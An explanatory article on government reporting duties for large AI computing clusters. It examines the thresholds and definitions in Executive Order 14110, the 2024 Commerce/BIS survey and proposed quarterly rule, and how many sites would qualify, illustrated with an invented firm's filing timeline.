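# Reporting Duties for Owners and Operators of Large Computing Clusters

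## What a computing cluster is and who controls it

Reporting duties for large computing clusters are legal requirements, proposed or in force, for anyone who owns or runs a very large set of AI computers to tell a government about it. They apply whatever the computers are used for, even if no one has trained a model on them yet. President Biden introduced such a duty in the United States through Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and legislators and agencies have reworked the idea several times since.

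Reporting duties for large clusters are appealing partly because the machines are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and therefore hard to control, while computing hardware is physical, so outsiders can detect and count it. The largest AI sites now have a power capacity of about a gigawatt, comparable to the needs of San Diego, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

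### Chips, servers and the network between them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processors (GPUs), many of them from NVIDIA; Google designs its own, called TPUs. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) surveyed some 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. To decide which unfamiliar chips to include, they looked for circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, support for short number formats, and memory that delivers data very quickly. AI chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, and servers sit in racks. One current rack, NVIDIA's GB300, holds 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

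A large model needs many such racks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up about a terabyte, too much for the 288 gigabytes of memory on a GB300 chip. One chip would also take too long. Pretraining, the first stage, used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or nearly 370 years of a single chip's time.

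Engineers therefore split the work in one of several ways. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of data. The groups then exchange their corrections so that all copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, different servers hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results along. Engineers can also split a single layer across several chips, which produces the heaviest traffic. With any of these methods, chips spend part of their time waiting for other chips, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle.

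This is why the network matters as much as the chips. Inside a rack, each of Reflection's chips could exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with its neighbours. Between racks, the rate was only 400 gigabits (0.05 terabytes) per second, so Reflection kept the heaviest traffic within the rack. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning machines at random on a 512-chip cluster can make a job two to three times slower. Because the chips are tightly coupled, one fault can also stop the whole job. Reflection's run had to recover from interruptions 103 times, and *RAPID-LLM* (2025) cites over 400 unexpected interruptions when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on about 16,000 chips.

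Answering users' questions with a finished model doesn't require chips to be as tightly connected as training does, so companies can spread the work over smaller and more distant sites. A cluster with good chips and a weak network might do this work well but train large models badly. Its network can be replaced, though. Pilz and colleagues put the price of doing so at roughly 10% to 20% of the system's total cost, and they counted poorly connected systems in their survey partly because the upgrade is comparatively easy.

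### Where one cluster ends

A computing cluster consists of many computers joined by a fast network so that they can work on one task. Sastry and colleagues use the term for any computing power "that can be viewed as a single system", even if it is spread over several places. They add that AI clusters usually sit in large data centers because distance slows communication.

Anyone who has to count clusters needs a firmer edge. Pilz and colleagues considered four: a single building, a single campus, a fixed radius of a few miles, or no distance limit at all, so that any set of machines capable of training a large model together counts as one. They settled on the campus. A single building would have cut some well-connected systems in two, and a radius requires exact locations that they mostly did not have. The purely functional test needs facts about network links that companies almost never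 publish. (A government with legal powers could demand those facts, so the researchers' reasons do not all carry over to a regulator.)

Epoch AI uses a slightly different unit, the "AI data center", which is one or more buildings close together, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", and one data center can hold several clusters. Software engineers also use "cluster" to mean a group of machines under one management program. For example, Reflection ran its test environments on more than 20 such clusters across two cloud providers and four regions, but people would not normally call each of these a supercomputer.

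### A speed and a quantity

Two numbers come up constantly in this area and are easy to confuse. Operations per second, or OP/s, is a speed. It measures how fast a cluster can compute. Training compute is a quantity, the total number of operations that went into one model. (Many sources write FLOP, for floating-point operation, and FLOP/s for the speed.)

Suppose a firm owns 1,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (OP/s). The cluster's theoretical maximum capacity, its speed if every chip ran at its rated peak, is 10¹⁸ OP/s. If the firm trains a model for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, and the chips average 40% of their peak, the training compute is 10¹⁸ × 1,000,000 × 0.4, or 4 × 10²³ operations. A firm with only 100 of the same chips, running at the same average rate, could reach that total in 116 days. If the first firm trained nothing, its training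 compute would be zero, but its cluster's capacity would still be 10¹⁸ OP/s.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the general formula for training compute as number of chips × peak speed per chip × duration × utilisation. Its second method ignores the hardware and uses 6 × the model's active parameters × number of training examples. The six is the sum of two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and roughly four more to work out the corrections.

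The two methods can be compared using Beam. The hardware method multiplies 6,144 chips by 2.25 × 10¹⁵ OP/s per chip over 21.9 days, then adjusts for average utilisation of 18% and the 77% of the time spent on work that survived into the finished run. This gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The second method gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, based on the 23.4 billion parameters Beam uses at a time and the 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on which Reflection pretrained it. The results differ by less than 10%, which is close enough for most regulatory purposes.

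### Why one cluster can have several capacities

Capacity sounds like something an owner could read off a label. In practice the label has several figures on it.

One reason is precision, the number of binary digits used to store each number. Shorter numbers take less memory and less work, so a chip can process more of them per second. Erben and colleagues say that halving the length typically doubles the speed, but this is only a rough guide for recent hardware. NVIDIA rates its newer Rubin chip at 4 × 10¹⁵ OP/s for 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit ones, more than four times as many. Developers mostly trained models with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s and then switched to 16-bit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now assumes 8-bit for most of the largest training runs, though Beam still used mainly 16-bit in 2026.

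Sparsity also affects a chip's rated speed. NVIDIA's chips can run up to twice as fast by skipping zeros when two of every four numbers in a block are zero. Most training does not use this, but NVIDIA's ratings for the GB300 assume it except where a footnote indicates otherwise. On its Rubin page, the company labels nearly all the comparable figures as *dense*, meaning without sparsity. An owner who copied the 8-bit rating from each page would report one figure with sparsity and one without.

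Here is what both choices do to a cluster of 6,144 GB300 chips, the size of the one that pretrained Beam, going by NVIDIA's ratings for a full rack:

| Number format | OP/s without sparsity | OP/s with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4-bit | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, and every one of them is a defensible reading of the same data sheet.

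Utilisation, the share of theoretical maximum capacity that a real task achieves, makes a larger difference. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts it at 40% to 70% for the training of leading models, which looks high as a general rule. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%, and Meta reported about 38% for Llama 3.1 405B. Reflection AI reached 21% when pretraining was running smoothly, and 7.7% in a later stage with very long texts. Capacity is lost when chips wait for data from memory or from each other. At 21%, Reflection's cluster was doing about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, roughly a fortieth of the highest figure in the table.

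Theoretical maximum capacity does not depend on utilisation, but a rule that requires it to be reported must still specify a number format and whether sparsity counts. The rule may also have to specify which chips count, since Reflection assigned only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to its main job and kept the rest as spares or for lesser work. At that rate, 6,144 chips on the main job would mean 96 racks, which hold 6,912 chips when full.

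### Who is who at one site

Up to six parties can have a hand in a single site:

- the landlord, which owns the building;
- the owner of the machines, which bought the chips and servers;
- the operator, which keeps them running from day to day;
- the cloud provider, which rents out computing power over the internet;
- the customer, which signs the rental contract;
- the model developer, which decides what to train and trains it.

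One company can fill all of these roles, or nearly every role can belong to a different firm. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and it warns that the owner of the chips "is not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility". The customer and the developer can also differ, for example when a parent company signs the contract for a subsidiary.

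Outsiders can identify some of these parties much more easily than others. Applications for building and air-quality permits often give the address, the facility's owner and the number of backup generators. They rarely show who rents the machines, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement at a given site is often secret. Epoch AI names an owner of the chips for 86 of the 96 sites in its database and a user for 71, and it marks some of those names as speculative.

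Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, prefer the term *compute provider* for any firm that supplies computing power to others or to its own AI developers. A cloud provider is a compute provider that rents out computing power. Meta mostly supplies itself, so it is a compute provider but not much of a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues chose a broad term so that a company could not escape a rule by describing its own use as internal. They also attach responsibility to the legal entity that owns and runs the data centers, and treat the individual building as secondary.

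### What a duty can attach to

A reporting duty needs a trigger, which is the fact that brings it into force. Lawmakers can base the trigger on any of three things, a training run, a cluster or a building.

Model-level reporting is tied to the training run. The developer must report on the model, including how much compute it took to train and, under some rules, how the developer tested and protected it. For example, the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

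Facility-level reporting covers the machines and the place that houses them, regardless of what triggers the report. One possible trigger is a building's electricity use. The report typically identifies the owner or operator, the location, and the size of the installation in chips, computing speed or megawatts.

Cluster-level reporting is facility-level reporting triggered by computing capacity. The owner or operator reports the cluster's existence, location and maximum possible OP/s, but need not mention any model.

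Sites rank differently by power than by computing speed, so a reporting trigger based on power may cover different sites than a trigger based on speed. In Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power for computing equipment, at 1,037 megawatts. It ranks third in computing capacity, with the equivalent of 818,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, has the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s on 946 megawatts, and Abilene has the equivalent of 1.02 million on 824 megawatts.

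## October 2023: the cluster test in Executive Order 14110

The idea that governments should know where large amounts of computing power are located is older than the order. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wanted governments to measure AI routinely, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. They wrote that the computing power used to develop a language model is directly related to the good or harm it can later do. A government that monitored where companies were using a lot of computing power could learn early who was likely to build the most capable systems. Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to estimate compute from published papers and did not suggest requiring anyone to report it. They also said they were not advocating privileged access to companies' intellectual property.

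Two years later, two former White House officials who had moved to RAND, a research organisation, proposed requiring companies to report large AI clusters. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that April, Matheny (2023) suggested using the Defense Production Act to do this, and gave more than 1,000 AI chips as an example of a large cluster. In September, Alstott (2023) set the threshold at more than 10,000 advanced chips in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He also wanted the clusters to have adequate cybersecurity, and their owners to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on them.

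Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, instead proposed that compute providers verify and record their largest customers, as banks do. The duty would apply when the total number of operations a customer bought exceeded a threshold. A provider can calculate that total from the hours of chip time billed. Egan and Heim also allowed for including companies that use their own computers, if those computers could exceed the threshold, which comes close to a test of capacity.

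The history of bank reporting is a warning that any reporting rule may be ignored or evaded. From 1972 until 1985, American banks largely failed to file the reports that the Bank Secrecy Act required. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in filings. Customers learned to split transactions to keep each one under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

### Who had to report, and what

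President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two reporting duties. Nobody had to report anything on the day of signing, because the order only instructed the department to act. As Matheny had suggested, the order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a national security law then 73 years old, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).

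Under Section 4.2(a)(i), companies that are developing powerful general-purpose models, or show that they intend to, must report their training plans, who holds the finished model's parameters, how they protect the training process and the parameters, and how the model performed in safety tests.

The cluster duty in section 4.2(a)(ii) is much shorter. It requires companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report that fact, including the cluster's existence, location and total available computing power. The clause does not cover what the machines do, who the customers are or how well the owner guards the building. Of Alstott's three requirements for clusters, it includes only reporting, though section 4.2(c) deals separately with foreign cloud customers.

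The cluster duty applies to more people than the model duty, which is limited to companies. It would cover a university or a very rich individual with such a cluster. *Possess* covers clusters that already existed in October 2023. *Acquire* and *develop* cover new ones, so the firm that built a cluster and the firm that took delivery could both report the same machines. The list of verbs omits *operate* and *rent*, so a company that ran or rented someone else's machines could not tell from the text alone whether it possessed a cluster.

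The word *potential* is also ambiguous, because large sites grow in stages. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a cloud provider, had the equivalent of 7,800 H100 chips at its site in Denton, Texas, in May 2025, 40,000 at the end of that year and 130,000 in February 2026. If a potential cluster is one that will be large enough when finished, a builder in CoreWeave's position would have to report before most of the machines arrived. If only present capacity counts, it could wait until February 2026, or perhaps a little earlier. The interim test described below refers to a cluster *having* a certain capacity, which favours the later date but makes the word *potential* redundant.

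It is also unclear how often an owner had to report. Model developers had to provide information "on an ongoing basis", but the cluster clause lacked those words. An owner who doubled a cluster would probably have had to report the expansion as a new development, but one who kept the same machines running might reasonably have thought a single report was enough.

### Place, network and speed

Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define which clusters count, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until then, an interim test applied. A cluster met it if all of the following were true:

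- its machines were physically co-located in a single data center;
- they were transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a figure that BIS proposed to raise to 300 in 2024;
- its theoretical maximum capacity was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

Because the machines must be co-located, the test counts only those in a single data center. If a company divides 10²⁰ OP/s evenly between data centers in two cities and trains a single model on both, neither data center meets the test, however fast the connection between them. A campus is harder to classify because the White House did not define "data center". Pilz and colleagues treated a campus as one system in their survey, but an owner who wanted to stay below the threshold could argue that each building was a separate data center.

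Transitive connection means connection through a chain. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even though no cable runs between them. A test that required direct connections would exclude large clusters, because linking every pair among just 1,000 servers would take 499,500 cables. Engineers instead connect servers to switches and switches to other switches. To apply the test, an owner would map all the machines and switches in the data center, ignore every link of 100 Gbit/s or less, and add up the computing capacity of each group that remained connected.

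This can give odd results. If a building has two halls of 6 × 10¹⁹ OP/s each and only slow links between them, it contains two clusters, neither large enough to report. A single fast cable between the halls turns them into one cluster of 1.2 × 10²⁰ OP/s, although one cable could not carry the traffic needed to train a large model efficiently across both. An owner could also avoid the duty by using links of exactly 100 Gbit/s, which is not "over" 100. The White House also left open whether four parallel links of 100 Gbit/s count as one link of 400. Limiting links to 100 Gbit/s would be a real drawback for anyone who wanted to train large models, though. Reflection AI, for example, used 400 Gbit/s between the racks that trained Beam.

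The network condition excludes some large collections of chips. Epoch AI notes that some owners build GPU clusters without the network that the most demanding AI work needs. Chips stored in a warehouse don't count either, because no network connects them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, calls for mandatory reporting of "hardware stockpiles", which would presumably cover these stored chips.

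Because the capacity condition uses a theoretical maximum, an idle cluster counts as much as a busy one. The phrase *for training AI* could limit the duty to clusters that someone intends to use for training. The more natural reading, since the phrase is attached to *capacity*, is that it covers any operations the machines could put towards training. A cluster that only answers users' questions would then qualify if its chips could also train a model. So would some clusters that do no AI work, since many owners use GPU clusters for unrelated tasks, as Epoch AI points out, even where the same chips could run AI. A hall of bitcoin-mining machines would not qualify on either reading, because the machines cannot train a model, however many integer operations they perform.

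### How many chips make 10²⁰ OP/s

Converting the capacity figure into chips takes a single division, but the owner has to choose a number format first. At 16-bit precision and without sparsity, NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip when President Biden signed the order, performs about 989 trillion OP/s. At 8-bit precision Epoch AI uses 1,979 trillion. That gives:

- 10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips at 16-bit;
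- 10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 chips at 8-bit.

So an owner with 70,000 H100s would have to report under one reading but not the other. Using the 8-bit rating with sparsity would lower the threshold again, to about 25,300 chips. But most training does not use sparsity, so the words *for training AI* are a reason not to use that figure.

The order defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and an integer operation in the same way for whole numbers, but it did not specify the length of the numbers in either case. Read literally, "assignment" would also include storing a number, which chip makers do not count in their ratings. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noticed the missing precision in the week of the signing. It listed 64-, 32-, 16- and 8-bit as possibilities and thought 16-bit the most likely, because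 AI companies usually reported their performance that way.

That was a sensible guess in 2023, but developers have since shifted towards 8-bit training. If the right format is whichever one they train with, the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold has halved, although nobody has amended it. Arguably, 8-bit was the right format from the start, because a *theoretical maximum* could mean the highest rating in any format suitable for training, and the H100 already supported 8-bit training in 2023.

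Newer chips lower the number further. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 20,096 of NVIDIA's B200 chips as equivalent to 50,773 H100s, or about 2.53 H100s per B200. That works out to 5 × 10¹⁵ OP/s per B200 at 8-bit, the same as for the B300, the AI chip in the GB300 rack. For the still newer Rubin chip, the table below uses NVIDIA's ratings. All the figures exclude sparsity.

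| Chip | Chips for 10²⁰ OP/s at 16-bit | Chips for 10²⁰ OP/s at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| B200 or B300 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 |

The 20,096 B200s in that example are in a building in Norway that CoreWeave uses. The cluster clause has no geographical limit, so it was also unclear whether an American company would have had to report machines abroad. At 8-bit precision the chips exceed 10²⁰ OP/s by about half a percent, and at 16-bit they reach only about half of it. Epoch AI estimates that the building has 42 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and cost about $1.6 billion. Even on the stricter reading, then, a cluster large enough to trigger reporting was far too expensive for small firms.

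As chips improve, however, the test reaches physically smaller sites. Microsoft has 12,963 H100s in San Antonio on 19 megawatts, according to Globaia. At that rate, a cluster of 101,000 H100s would need about 148 megawatts. A cluster of B200s could reach the same 16-bit capacity with about 84 megawatts.

### How the cluster test relates to the model test

The order's interim reporting threshold for most models was more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A cluster at the capacity trigger of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach that threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days, at its theoretical peak. It would take about 29 days at 40% utilisation, and 55 days at the 21% that Reflection AI reached with Beam. The cluster test therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model within a month or two. This is a plausible reason for choosing 10²⁰, though the White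 House did not explain its choice.

(The calculation assumes that both tests count the same kind of operation. If the owner rates the cluster at 8-bit and the developer trains at 16-bit, the times roughly double.)

By this measure, the order was much more lenient than RAND's proposals. The figures in the table are based on H100 chips running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Source | Smallest cluster to report | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
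|---|---|---|
| Matheny | about 1,000 chips | 8 years |
| Alstott | about 10,000 chips | 293 days |
| Executive Order 14110 | about 101,000 chips | 29 days |

Alstott described 10²⁶ operations as several times more than anyone had used for an AI system by September 2023. His advice would have required reports on even clusters that would need most of a year to train a model with that much computation, while the order covered only those that could do so quickly. The higher threshold spares many owners from reporting, but it misses a developer willing to train for months on a medium-sized cluster.

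That developer would still have to report the model, so the two duties complement each other. If a company trained a model for ten months on 10,000 H100s, it would have to report the model, but the owner of the machines would have nothing to report. A company that used 150,000 H100s only to answer users' questions would have to report the cluster but no new model. The cluster duty is almost no help with models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for them, and about 100 H100s, a thousandth of the cluster size that an owner had to report, could reach it in 29 days on the same assumptions.

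### How many clusters met the test

Probably no cluster reached the threshold in October 2023, at least if capacity is measured at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's record of the world's largest AI sites begins in August 2024, ten months after the order. Google's Papillion site then led with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, about a fifth short of the threshold. Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, overtook it in September with 100,000, 1% short. Another Epoch AI dataset also implies about 100,000 for the leading cluster at the end of 2024.

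In February 2025, Colossus 1 reached 200,000 and became the first site in Epoch AI's record to pass the 16-bit trigger. President Trump had revoked the order the month before. So on the reading that Data Center Dynamics thought most likely, no site in the record was large enough to meet the interim test while the order was in force.

At 8-bit precision, the threshold falls to 50,500 H100s. Papillion was well above that threshold by August 2024, and Colossus 1 had nearly twice the threshold number a month later. It is harder to tell whether any cluster already qualified in October 2023, because Epoch AI's data mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and could easily miss one.

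The number has grown quickly since. By 10 June 2026, 25 sites in the Epoch AI record were above the 16-bit trigger and 34 were above the 8-bit one. Epoch AI later lowered its estimates for two of the 25 to below the 16-bit trigger: Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China, and Lake Mariner, which Anthropic uses. Lake Mariner passed the trigger again on 31 October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and two Meta sites, Los Lunas and Aiken, passed it within a few days of that. This makes at least 26 sites by early November, unless Epoch AI has lowered other estimates too. The largest, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s in Epoch AI's latest figures, nearly 15 times the 16-bit trigger.

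These are counts of sites, but the order's test applied to clusters. The buildings at a site need not share a network, so a site above the trigger might contain several clusters that are each below it. The estimates are also rough. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Google's site at The Dalles, with an estimated 110,000 H100 equivalents, could be above or below the 16-bit trigger.

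The count may also be too low. Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It generally includes only sites that will have about 100 megawatts or more for computing equipment when finished, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. A cluster of B200s can meet the order's test with 84 megawatts, or 42 at 8-bit precision, so the data are least complete for clusters near the threshold. The missing sites probably affect the count more than the listed sites that are really several small clusters, but nobody outside the companies can check. A mandatory report of each cluster's location and capacity would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

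The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so any fixed capacity figure will soon cover many more clusters than it did at first. Pilz and colleagues projected that, if the trends they observed continued, the leading AI supercomputer would reach 2 × 10²² OP/s at 16-bit precision in 2030, 200 times the interim figure. Egan and Heim had wanted the government to review its threshold regularly for this sort of reason. They thought it might have to come down if better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, but could go up if society became better at coping with such models. The requirement in section 4.2(b) to update the test allowed either change.

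## 2024: the first survey and the proposed quarterly reports

President Biden's order gave the Commerce Department until 28 January 2024 to act. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to national defence. On 26 January it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential *dual-use foundation models*. The order uses this term for large general-purpose models that are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that threaten security, the economy or public health. BIS described the survey in September, when it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

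The White House said in January that Commerce was already requiring companies to report on large computing clusters and models. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, inferred in September that the White House was referring to the survey. But a survey of model developers could easily miss a firm that only rented out machines. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, an alert from another law firm, mentions responses from major compute providers too. Both accounts could be correct, since several of the largest compute providers also train models.

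The law behind the survey makes the answers confidential, so the public knows very little about them. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 members, gives some idea of the questions in its letter *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). The letter discusses questions about models, covering benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, "pauses" in development and the role of outside evaluators.

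BIS estimated in September that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters. This estimate may draw on the survey answers, though it is odd that an agency with completed surveys could not rule out zero. BIS may have kept the range wide to protect what companies had told it, or it may not have known the number. It cited Epoch AI's public data rather than its own survey when it wrote that the model threshold was higher than all or virtually all models in use.

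### The Defense Production Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the survey a pilot in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS now wanted to collect similar information every quarter under the same law.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain whatever information he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can also inspect companies' premises, take sworn testimony and require companies to keep records. The section expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the Act defines to include energy production, homeland security and space. An earlier executive order delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, which delegated them to BIS.

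The government has mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of a single industry, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock's (2024) analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. One such study, in 1994, was about artificial intelligence. The proposed duty to report every quarter, with no end date, was new.

BIS argued that makers of military equipment, sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI models and will need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. It said the government must therefore know whether American companies will produce enough of these models, and whether the models are reliable and secure. To find out, the government needs to know how many companies are developing them, plan to develop them, or "have the computing hardware necessary" to do so.

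BIS offered little reason for counting clusters beyond that last phrase. The reason is fairly conventional, though, since a count of machines resembles an ordinary survey of industrial capacity much more than a request for safety-test results does.

### Who would have to report

The rule would apply to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. BIS said that universities and research centres count as companies.

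Including foreign branches partly settles a question that the order had left open. An American firm that ran a large cluster in Norway through a branch would have to report it. If it held the same machines through a separate Norwegian company, that company would fall outside the definition, and the American parent could argue that it did not possess the cluster itself. There is a gap in the other direction too. A foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas seems to escape, because the words about being located in the United States apply only to individuals. (In practice it would probably set up an American subsidiary, which would have to report.)

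Bullock notes that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply, but the draft set no amounts. BIS planned to collect the reports under the approval it already held for industry surveys. The approval matters because federal law protects anyone who ignores a government questionnaire that lacks a valid control number.

### The revised cluster test

BIS kept the capacity figure from the order and changed much of what surrounded it.

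| Condition | Order's interim test, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Co-located in a single data center | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum capacity | 10²⁰ OP/s | More than 10²⁰ OP/s |
| Sparsity | Unspecified | Excluded |
| One multiply-accumulate | Unspecified | Two operations |
| Number format | Unspecified | Unspecified |

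Without the co-location condition, machines in separate buildings could in principle count as one cluster, although BIS kept the words "data center networking" in the rule.

The higher network threshold excludes some clusters that the order would have covered, such as one with links of 200 Gbit/s. It also makes the duty easier to avoid, since an owner could use links of up to 300 Gbit/s, instead of 100, without having to report.

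The other two changes rule out some readings of the capacity figure. Excluding sparsity removes the lowest possible threshold for NVIDIA's H100, about 25,300 chips. The second change concerns the multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI computing, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. It counts as two operations, as chip makers already assume. An owner who counted it as one would have halved every chip's rating, and could have held about 202,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, instead of 101,000, before having to report.

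BIS still did not say how many bits long the numbers should be. This was the most important ambiguity in September 2024, when the two largest sites in Epoch AI's record were above the 8-bit threshold and below the 16-bit one. SIIA asked BIS for consistent measurement and recommended a method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, did the same. But that method is for measuring training compute, and a cluster's owner could not have used it to decide which chip rating to use.

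Commenters paid little attention to the new test. CCIA described the thresholds as based on those in the order. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, wanted BIS to create a register of chips and even recommended using the order's original definition for it, including co-location.

### One cluster, from notice to silence

Suppose the draft rule is in force and Harrow Compute, an invented Delaware firm that trains no models, plans to take possession of 60,000 B200 chips in Ohio on 1 September. The chips can perform about 1.5 × 10²⁰ OP/s at 16-bit precision, so the cluster exceeds the threshold in either number format. Notices are due on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, and each covers the following six months.

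- **15 January.** Harrow has nothing to report, because the six months end on 15 July.
- **15 April.** The six months now run to 15 October. Harrow emails BIS to say that it plans to acquire a large cluster.
- **1 May.** BIS sends its questions. Harrow has 30 calendar days to answer all of them, until 31 May.
- **10 June.** BIS tells Harrow that its answers are incomplete. Harrow has 14 days to send a corrected version, until 24 June. If that is incomplete as well, Harrow gets another 14 days.
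- **1 July.** BIS asks Harrow to clarify one answer. This time Harrow has seven days, but it can ask for an extension.
- **15 July.** Harrow sends a second notice, since the cluster is still a plan for the next six months.
- **15 October.** Harrow reports that it acquired the cluster during the quarter that has just ended.
- **The next seven quarters.** If Harrow has no further plans of this kind, it sends seven short emails to say so, the last of them in July of the third year. After that it can stay silent until it plans another cluster or a very large training run.

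The word *potential* in the order had left builders unsure whether to report an unfinished cluster. The six-month window resolves this fairly well. Under it, Harrow has to report about four and a half months before the machines arrive.

Harrow's duties while the cluster is simply running are much less clear. The reportable activities are acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, which don't include keeping one running. But BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that a company would keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements. If owning a large cluster is enough to meet them, Harrow would have to file for as long as it owned the cluster. CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to clarify this, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

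CCIA suggested that an owner with nothing new to report should just affirm that the cluster was still operating. This would be less work for companies than repeating a full report, and more useful to the government than silence. Without any report, BIS might not know by the fourth year whether Harrow's cluster still existed. Harrow could have sold it to a foreign company that had no duty to report the purchase.

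BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours a year each, or about two weeks of one person's work per quarter. With only five, it would be 1,000 hours a year each. All three trade associations said the estimate was too low, though none offered its own figure. The Chamber listed the people who would have to contribute, from engineers and safety testers to the business teams that forecast customer demand for computing power.

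BIS did not divide its estimate between models and clusters. Models presumably account for most of it, since a cluster's owner already knows where its machines are and how many it bought. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) called the costs minimal compared with those of running a large cluster. This is hard to dispute, since a cluster near the threshold can cost more than a billion dollars.

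### Two gaps in the draft

When BIS writes to Harrow on 1 May, what does it ask? The draft listed four topics that the questions must cover:

- plans for training dual-use foundation models, and the security of that training;
- who owns and holds the models' parameters, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws in a model;
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

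The first three topics don't apply to a company that only owns machines. The last could cover a cluster, but only if BIS treats it as a security concern. BIS would learn from Harrow's notice that the cluster was coming, but the list doesn't include its location or capacity, the two details the order specifically required.

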